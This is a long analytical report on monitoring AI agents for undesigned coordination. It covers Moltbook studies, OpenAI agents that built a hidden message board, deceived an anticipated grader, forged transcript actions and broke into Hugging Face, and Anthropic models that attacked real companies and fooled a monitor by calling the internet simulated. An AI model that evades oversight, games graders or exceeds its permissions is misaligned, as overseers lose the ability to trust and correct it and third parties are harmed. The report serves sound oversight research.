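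ratio = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its checks scores 0.71, and one that skips more than a quarter of its checks scores above 0.5. Neither would count as autonomous, even though no human intervened.

The schedule also changed during Li's study. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that made 20 posts four hours apart and then 40 posts half an hour apart would score about 1.0.

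Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the timing of 100 of the most active agents. Using their own cut-off of 0.7, they classed 99 as irregular, yet half of the gaps between one agent's 58,995 actions were about 0.012 seconds or less, too short for a person to have been typing. This shows that automated accounts can be highly irregular, but it doesn't directly test Li's figures, because it counts comments as well as posts. Li had left comments out because agents write them in reaction to others.

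Some irregularity in the timing of agents' activity comes from people who have no influence on the content. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes, and restarted sessions by hand when a server ran short of resources or hit a limit. Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity on Moltbook peaked during American and European business hours. This might mean that people were prompting their agents, but it could also be because OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, many of which are switched off at night.

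*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) presents three Moltbook agents with machine signatures that rule out a person controlling them. Regular timing can also suggest automation, but irregular timing doesn't prove that a person wrote the posts. Li's 15.3% is therefore closer to a minimum for autonomous agents than to an estimate of their total share, and the 54.8% probably includes many agents that nobody was prompting.

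### Who started the religion?

Li traced six widespread themes, including Crustafarianism, hostility to humans and claims of consciousness, and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Li used keyword searches to find the earliest post on each theme, then looked up the timing of its author's posts. Three of the authors posted at irregular intervals. The author of the first hostile post had a ratio of 0.88, in the middle range, and the other two could not be classified.

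That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous. If we picked four of them at random, there would be a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was autonomous. Knowing who first posted about a theme also doesn't explain why other agents took it up.

The themes also faded after the shutdown. Hostile content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, and Crustafarianism from 0.51% to 0.18%. Li takes this as evidence that the themes depended on people, who had to reconnect their agents. But the phrase "my human" fell about as sharply, from 17.2% to 4.4%. Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had done for their human. The themes could also have faded because new agents with other interests joined.

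Li may well be right that people staged much of what made the headlines. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The economist Alex Imas told the German broadcaster DW that a few posts were directly linked to people trying to sell products. Tracing posts to their owners provides better evidence than the timing does, but only for a few posts.

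Timing was more useful for comparing accounts. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li had collected up to 5 February, and almost all on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the four accounts to a single operator running a script. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator, but independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together by chance.

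### One set of instructions for everyone

Much of the agents' shared behaviour came from the forum itself. Each agent regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the instructions, using 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days. Every example of how to post posted to the community "general", and 63% of posts went there. For the first month, the checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts, and 91% of authors never commented in their own threads.

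Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. There was no control group, and posting had surged after the previous change a few days earlier, so the new wording may not have caused the whole fall. A limit on new agents had a larger effect, cutting their average first-day actions from 33 to 4. But Moltbook enforced that limit, so the drop is weak evidence of how closely agents follow advice.

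Other habits, such as a flattering tone and similar vocabulary in every community, did not change with the instructions, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute them to the language models. Instructions and language models are both common causes, which can make agents behave alike without the agents influencing one another.

### Did the agents work together?

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for signs of organisation among 90,704 Moltbook agents over about three weeks. They grouped the agents by their position in the network of replies and mentions, and 93.5% fell into one group that did very little. Another 4.9% were active contributors, and 77 agents were the most central hubs.

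They then searched 60,045 technical threads for joint problem-solving, counting those that involved at least three agents, had at least five comments, and lasted at least half an hour. Only 164 threads qualified. Moltbook's agents seldom even appeared to work together, unlike the OpenAI agents that coordinated unprompted in 2026.

Yee and Koh scored each thread from 0 to 1 on whether it contained code, tests, valid syntax and substantial comments. The group threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than single-agent threads of similar length in the same community (Cohen's d = −0.88), and only 11 of the 164 group threads reached 0.5.

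This doesn't show that working together made the agents perform worse. Agents may have gathered around harder problems, as Yee and Koh acknowledge, and matching threads by length and community does not correct for that. The score also depends so heavily on code that a group that solved a problem in plain words could get at most 0.3.

The data did not record which language model each agent used. This matters most for another of Yee and Koh's results, that 10,323 phrases and habits had spread from agent to agent. They counted a phrase as spreading if at least two agents used it, even if it was only two words long. Two copies of one model could easily produce the same two words without either reading the other's posts.

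### Information that no single agent carries

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, offers a more direct test of whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. Riedl's main score is

score = I(group now; group next) − sum of I(each agent now; group next)

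where I is the mutual information between the two things in brackets. A positive score means that the state of the whole group predicts its future better than the separate contributions of its members, added together.

Suppose two agents each choose high or low at random, and the group's state is whether their choices match. If that state never changes, knowing it fully predicts the next round's state. Knowing only one agent's choice doesn't help, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose ten agents always make the same choice as one another, and that choice fully predicts the group's next state, which is equally likely to be high or low. Each agent's choice then provides the full bit of information by itself, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. The test is therefore suited to finding agents that complement one another, and it can miss a group whose agents all act alike.

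Riedl had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which the agents were also told to think about what others might guess.

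The main score was significant in only about 3.5% of individual groups, no more than expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Pooling all the groups gave a highly significant result. A second test, of pairs of agents, was significant in about 32% of groups. The main score may therefore be useful for detecting that coordination exists somewhere in a large set of groups, but it is of little use for identifying which ones.

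Riedl's third measure was how well any three agents together predicted the group's next error. They predicted it only in groups told to think about others. But those groups did not solve the game significantly more often, and their coordination was at least partly a response to that instruction.

The results also depend on how the analyst prepares the data. Riedl normally sorted the guesses into two bands, high and low. With three bands and a correction for steady trends, the pair test detected coordination under the first two sets of instructions but not the third. When Riedl instead subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that search without coordinating, the test detected coordination only under the third set.

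The game is also far easier to analyse than a forum, because it has one task, a complete record of every move and a single measure of the whole group's performance, the group's error. Moltbook has no such measure, so an analyst would have to devise one before using the test there.

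## OpenAI's agents in 2026: coordination that went unnoticed

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and test runs left notes for one another in a shared storage system, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. In July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 left their isolated test environment and joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the agents was working for a customer.

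It is the clearest known case of unplanned coordination in a fleet of agents, because OpenAI had kept both the messages and the agents' reasoning, while researchers who studied Moltbook had only the posts. OpenAI's technical report on the case and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the second report.

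### Ten weeks of notes

The storage system supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own. The agents used login details OpenAI had given them, so at first there was no break-in for a security tool to detect.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed |
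|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes and found each other's | OpenAI reports no alert |
| About 26 May | Went on using the message board | An internal team saw an agent using it |
| 27 June | Scanned the network during a cybersecurity test | A security tool raised an alert; staff found the message board but let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the storage system until it failed | Staff found that agents had compromised the system, and rebuilt it |
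| 7–8 July | Started a new board within a day of the tests resuming | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | Continued to run | Hugging Face announced a security incident; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and, a day later, to connect its agents with Hugging Face |

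OpenAI learned of the intrusion nine days after it began and four days after the victim announced it. OpenAI made the connection when its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials.

The coordination went unnoticed only by the people who could have acted on it. Some staff had seen the board in May, and others identified it on 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise in early July that the board existed or that the communication mattered. They noticed the outage because it stopped work, and they treated it as a security fault in one piece of software.

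### What showed up across runs

The clearest aggregate signal was in the storage system. The part that served as the main board held about 20 million files and directories when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files, and agents had begun the name of each one with the same two letters so that it would appear at the top of a list. METR sampled the rest and estimated that less than 5% looked like ordinary use. Anyone who had checked what this part contained would have seen that something was wrong without opening a transcript. The signal also appeared early, as 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the main board's first three hours.

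Identical material in separate runs was another signal. Agents packaged code, posted it in pieces and reassembled it elsewhere, so the same files turned up in runs that should have had nothing in common. Copies of one model may choose the same file name without any contact, but they will not independently produce the same long random string. Some of OpenAI's agents posted cryptographic keys to prove who they were. If one agent's key appears in another agent's run, shared training is a very unlikely explanation.

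Other patterns were visible only in counts:

- No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.
- On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes. The next highest figure in the surrounding 16 hours was four. Agents had been trying a risky experiment on their own systems, and METR thinks they probably crashed them, though it did not confirm this.
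- In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI found this only in a later review, and a monitor that merely counted incidents would have missed it.

A reviewer judging runs one at a time might see an oddly named directory, a borrowed file or a crash, and dismiss each one. The agents also divided the work, so no single transcript contained the whole intrusion. One agent found and posted credentials, some used them, and others assigned tasks.

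But in this case reading single runs would probably have been enough to raise the alarm. The agents' reasoning was candid, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Agents that used the board were also common enough to find by random sampling. METR gives the number of agents in the July tests only as tens of thousands. If there were as many as 90,000, about 1.3% used the board, and a random sample of 200 transcripts would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.987²⁰⁰).

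The transcripts were very long, so software would have had to do most of the reading. OpenAI had such software, but had used it mainly on its internal coding agents and not on research runs. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion about a case it already knew, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June.

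Single runs were much worse at showing how the group worked, as METR found in its own investigation. The team first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked for signs of the intrusion, and took the word "PHASEONE" in them for a stage of some project. It learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had been directing many of the others only after it later received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected because they mentioned the board.

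### A passing score by any means

In the July test, ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents given one of these mostly looked for another way to get a passing score.

Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. As METR understands it, the agents could have got full marks at once but instead spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected.

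The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and tagged every motive that appeared in their reasoning:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
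| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model did the tagging, and METR did not check it in detail, but the first figure is so high that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. The agents were pursuing the score on their assigned task by methods their instructions prohibited. METR found no sign that they had a separate goal of harming Hugging Face.

Some behaviour is harder to explain if each agent was seeking its own score. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could end their runs. One agent with a large budget agreed because it thought it was already disqualified, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had little to lose and nothing to gain, so its own score does not explain why it agreed. METR also saw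 no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

Rebuilding the storage system accidentally tested whether the coordination would return after a disturbance. OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July, and agents set up new ones on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. By this report's definition, that looks like goal-directed behaviour. However, these agents were fresh runs that could not remember the old board. OpenAI points out that it had trained the main model while the earlier board existed, and that this training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. The coordination therefore probably returned because the model had learned it as a habit.

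OpenAI had deliberately trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this behaviour carried over to situations without the tool. If so, the coordination was an unintended result of deliberate training, which qualifies the claim that nobody designed it. METR could not check this explanation, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside its remit.

The conditions of the attack differed too much from ordinary customer use to estimate how often customers' agents might do the same. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers do use, but its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Many agents had impossible tasks and several days to work on them. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack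 infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that customers' agents get.

### Owners, vetoes and mailboxes

After about ten hours, PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. METR estimates that this successor sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with the successor. Other agents were the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face.

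The agents also developed rules under which an "owner" controlled a shared resource and others could call for a "HOLD" or a "VETO". One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. The rules did not always work so well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections before taking a risky step. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically.

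METR could sometimes tell whether a practice had spread or agents had invented it separately, which the Moltbook data rarely allowed. An agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own. A third then looked at an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would use "this new convention". The second and third cases would have looked alike in the message records alone.

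Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did, so a company cannot count on agents to report one another.

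### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the run that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although most transcripts had small gaps.

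At least 96 transcripts also showed an action or result that had not occurred, because agents were testing ways to fool the grader they imagined. The forgeries METR found were small and obvious, but METR cannot rule out better ones. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless the two are referring to different logs. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning and rarely discussed hiding anything from people, which made the investigation easier than it may be with other agents.

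The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed any lies.

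OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the notes in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They do not know why many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. They also found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

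OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from omissions it marks. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes stronger criticism, including the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's statement that the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. The evidence published so far supports the account of what the agents did well, but the explanation of why OpenAI missed it for so long comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

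### Posts on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been posting publicly. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts, mostly on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents were doing timed web research and used the wiki to share answers. They signed with 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

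The change was clearly visible in the wiki's traffic. The wiki had received 20 edits in the previous ten years, and agents made about 13,000 in the week from 16 June. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a volunteer moderator had noticed the first posts by 2 June and deleted them as spam. When the deletions resumed later that month, an agent worked out that the moderator was going through the pages alphabetically and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

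The researchers found the posts in late August, while looking for signs of unauthorised agents after the Hugging Face incident. They asked the language model Kimi K3 what kinds of website such agents might be able to write on, and its list included early wikis. They then used a script to check each kind.

About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this was weak evidence of who ran them because anyone can choose such a name. The wiki's visitor records were better evidence. The first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day. On 26 June, there were visits from 33 such addresses. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after Reuters reported the discovery on 4 September.

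The claim that OpenAI's staff found the posts in June and shut the agents down is still an inference. The run might have ended that day anyway, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the posts. If the claim is right, some staff had known for several days that agents were communicating in public when others decided on 27 June to let the cybersecurity test continue.

Von Arx and colleagues think these were different agents from those that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents settled on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded runs that used it, so later agents had already learned to go there. Reading the agents' reasoning might explain this, but outsiders have only the posts. Some deleted pages are also lost, because the wiki kept no copy of very short edits.

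### Volunteers searching the web

Within hours of the report, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites. He had given the published posts to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Von Arx and colleagues have added ten sites to their report.

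Most of the volunteers' finds are just a few posts, and much of the activity lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers have not linked most of the sites to any company, since they cannot see who was running the agents. Their method is a form of signature detection, so it misses agents that write differently from the ones already caught. Anyone who has read the published posts can also imitate them, so a match is now weaker evidence than it was in August.

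## How AI companies search agent transcripts for misbehaviour

The volunteers who look for stray agents on the web see only what the agents post. The companies that run agents can also search the agents' transcripts, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from large searches.

### OpenAI's monitor of coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and grades any misbehaviour by severity. People review the more serious cases. In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity.

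If OpenAI monitored at least 10 million runs, at most about one in 10,000 produced a moderate alert. Some agents tried to get around restrictions, for example by calling other copies of the model, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI saw no evidence of motives beyond the assigned task, but motives can be hard to read from a transcript. For example, one agent began writing fake orders to delete files after an automated process had asked it for the time hundreds of times. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, but it may also have been trying to make the questions stop.

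OpenAI had no reliable estimate of how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but employees probably report mainly what is easy to notice.

### What finding nothing shows

A search that finds nothing still limits how common the thing can be. Suppose a share p of all runs are true cases, and the monitor's recall is r. Each run then has a probability p × r of producing a correct alert, and the probability that N independent runs produce none is

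(1 − p × r)^N ≈ e^(−p × r × N)

This falls to 5% when p × r × N is about 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one alert more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is

highest plausible rate = 3 / (N × r)

For 10 million runs, the bound depends heavily on recall:

| Recall | Highest plausible rate | Cases this would mean in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
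| 10% | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |

Searching more runs lowers the rate in the middle column but doesn't change the number of cases in the last column, which is always 3 divided by the recall. A company that fears a single disastrous run therefore gains more from improving recall than from searching more runs.

The bound also applies only to the kind of run the company searched. OpenAI's agents started their message board two months after the March report, in research runs that the monitor mostly did not cover.

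When agents coordinate, their runs are not independent, so 10 million runs contain far fewer than 10 million separate chances to observe misbehaviour. Suppose the agents share systems in groups of 1,000, and either all the agents in a group misbehave together or none do. That makes 10,000 groups, and finding nothing is consistent with three of them coordinating, even with perfect recall. Those three groups would contain 3,000 misbehaving agents, whereas the formula for independent runs gives an upper limit of three.

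Group behaviour can also be easier to detect. A monitor that catches only 1% of misbehaving runs would almost certainly flag at least one in a group of 1,000 such runs, if its misses were independent. But if all the agents describe their actions in the same innocent terms, the monitor may miss the whole group.

Other organisations have also reported finding nothing. On 31 August, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. To put an upper limit on how often such hacking happens, a reader would need to know how many runs the scan covered and what share of real cases it could catch.

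### Anthropic's two scans

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later and had found three incidents by the next day. The company searched 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet.

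In each incident, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

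Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, to save time, the company relied on an AI agent for its first search, and the agent overlooked a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine.

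Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", though there may have been milder ones. The table counts each of the seven runs involved as one transcript.

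| | First scan | Wider scan |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | about 481 million |
| Passed to a second stage | not applicable | 9.2 million (1.9%) |
| Incidents found | 3 | 4 |
| Runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Rate of true cases | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 69 million |

Only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that reached the second stage was a true case, so even a very low false-positive rate there would have produced far more false alarms than correct detections.

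The first scan's rate is almost 3,000 times the second's because the populations were so different. In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude probably had neither a reason nor a way to attack a real company. Such behaviour could be common where it had both. Anthropic later simulated exercises that an agent could solve only by going outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The automated tester was trying to provoke the model, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But a low rate across all transcripts may mean only that the conditions for misbehaviour seldom arose.

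Random sampling would have been a poor way to find these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts before July. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six cases (1 − 0.9⁶). But sampling would probably have revealed OpenAI's message board, because so many agents used it.

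### Finding the same cases again

The wider scan found all four known incidents, but four is too small a sample to show that it had good recall. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). At that recall, finding nothing new would be consistent with about six more cases. Counting seven runs instead of four incidents would raise the lowest plausible recall to 65%, but four of those runs involved attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so a search that found one would probably find the rest.

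The known cases were also easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic designed the wider scan after finding the four incidents, and its first stage looked for internet access, which all four involved. If an agent did damage inside a private network, its transcript might have contained no public address, and the first stage would then have discarded the transcript. Both scans also used AI for much of the searching, so they may have missed some of the same kinds of incident.

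The missed batch is better evidence about recall than the four rediscoveries, because Anthropic did not know about the fourth incident when it ran the first scan. That scan found three of the four incidents now known, a recall of 75%. There may be other incidents that nobody has found, so the true recall could be lower.

### When the alarm fails

Anthropic also checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and treated the actions as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

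Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not solve the problem, however. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged nothing in the actions alone. An agent's reasoning helps show what it intended, but is poor evidence of whether a target is real. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch these behaviours reliably. But it built them after the incidents, so this test has the same weakness as checking whether a monitor can find known cases again.

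The other failure was in human review. During 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and its automated monitors flagged some that rewarded cheating or did not work properly. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so those flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. None of these flags concerned the runs in which Claude attacked real companies.

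Mistakes like these also make the monitor's precision look lower than it is, because the company records a false alarm whenever a reviewer rejects a correct flag. The company may then make the monitor less sensitive, which would lower its recall. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### What the agents were trying to do

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. By September the company thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the incidents happened because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm in the narrow pursuit of the assigned task.

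Anthropic tested this by restarting a model from a point in its transcript, changing the evidence in front of it, and observing what it did next. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, researchers made it clearer that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Telling the model unambiguously that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

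Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It had already identified the company as real, and a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. The model engaged with the company's systems in 67% of re-runs with the record and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore seems to have depended more on permission than on whether the target was real, which a log of the original attack could not have shown.

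Anthropic found no sign of coordination or of goals beyond the assigned task. The experiments fit that conclusion, since an agent whose ultimate goal was to harm a company would have less reason to stop when told the company was off limits. But Anthropic relied mainly on the models' reasoning and their answers to questions, and Mythos 5's answers varied with their supposed audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the researchers described the question as private.

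The finding about coordination is also limited, because each agent worked alone and had little opportunity to coordinate. Four runs attacked the same company because of the shared exercise and the similar company name, though someone who saw only the victim's logs could mistake this for a joint attack. Nobody found any communication between the runs, but they may not have been fully independent, because the model found accounts on the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

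Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs, which suggests that the training mattered more than the instructions.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

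A company can also look for patterns across many conversations without judging each one for misbehaviour. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. A language model answers the same question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, while leaving out private details. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. A language model then writes a title and summary for each group. To protect privacy, the system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any summary that contains private information.

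In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 real conversations cost about $49.

Clio can reveal coordination that is not visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated because the group was so large, and found that the accounts were working together. For investigations like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In this case, though, the users were coordinating, not the copies of Claude that answered them.

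Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare cases. It would probably have detected hundreds of agents leaving notes for one another, but not seven transcripts in 481 million. A random sample of 250,000 of those 481 million would have had about a 1 in 275 chance of including any of the seven. Even if the sample had included one, Clio's minimum group size would have removed it.

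Clio is even less reliable as evidence of agents' goals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if the question demands one, even without supporting evidence. In its example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might conclude that someone who requested book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. An analyst who asked what hidden goal the assistant was pursuing in each conversation could therefore get groups of hidden goals even if the assistant had none.

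The guidance recommends letting Claude answer that there is nothing notable, but this would not make the group sizes reliable, because the summaries tend to overstate problems and two analyses of the same conversations produce different groups. The published accuracy figure applies to topics, and the original tests did not cover questions about the model's own behaviour. Analysts can use Clio to find behaviour worth investigating, but they need a separate classifier to estimate how common it is and experiments like those on Opus 4.7 to find out what the agent is responding to.

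Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights and begun letting outsiders use it. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received only group summaries and counts, so they could not check surprising results against the conversations themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. The studies also excluded business customers, who probably run many of the largest fleets of agents.

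If AI companies gave outsiders more detail, their results would be easier to check, but users' privacy would be at greater risk. Auditors at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the summaries Anthropic released. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that personal details can leak despite its protections. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group, which will protect people better but hide more of the small groups in which unusual behaviour would first appear.

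## What a credible monitoring programme would require

A monitoring programme is credible if it would probably find undesigned goals or coordination where they exist, would rarely report them where they don't, and could lead someone to act. Finding the behaviour is not enough, because people may not intervene. OpenAI's staff, for example, identified their agents' message board on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue.

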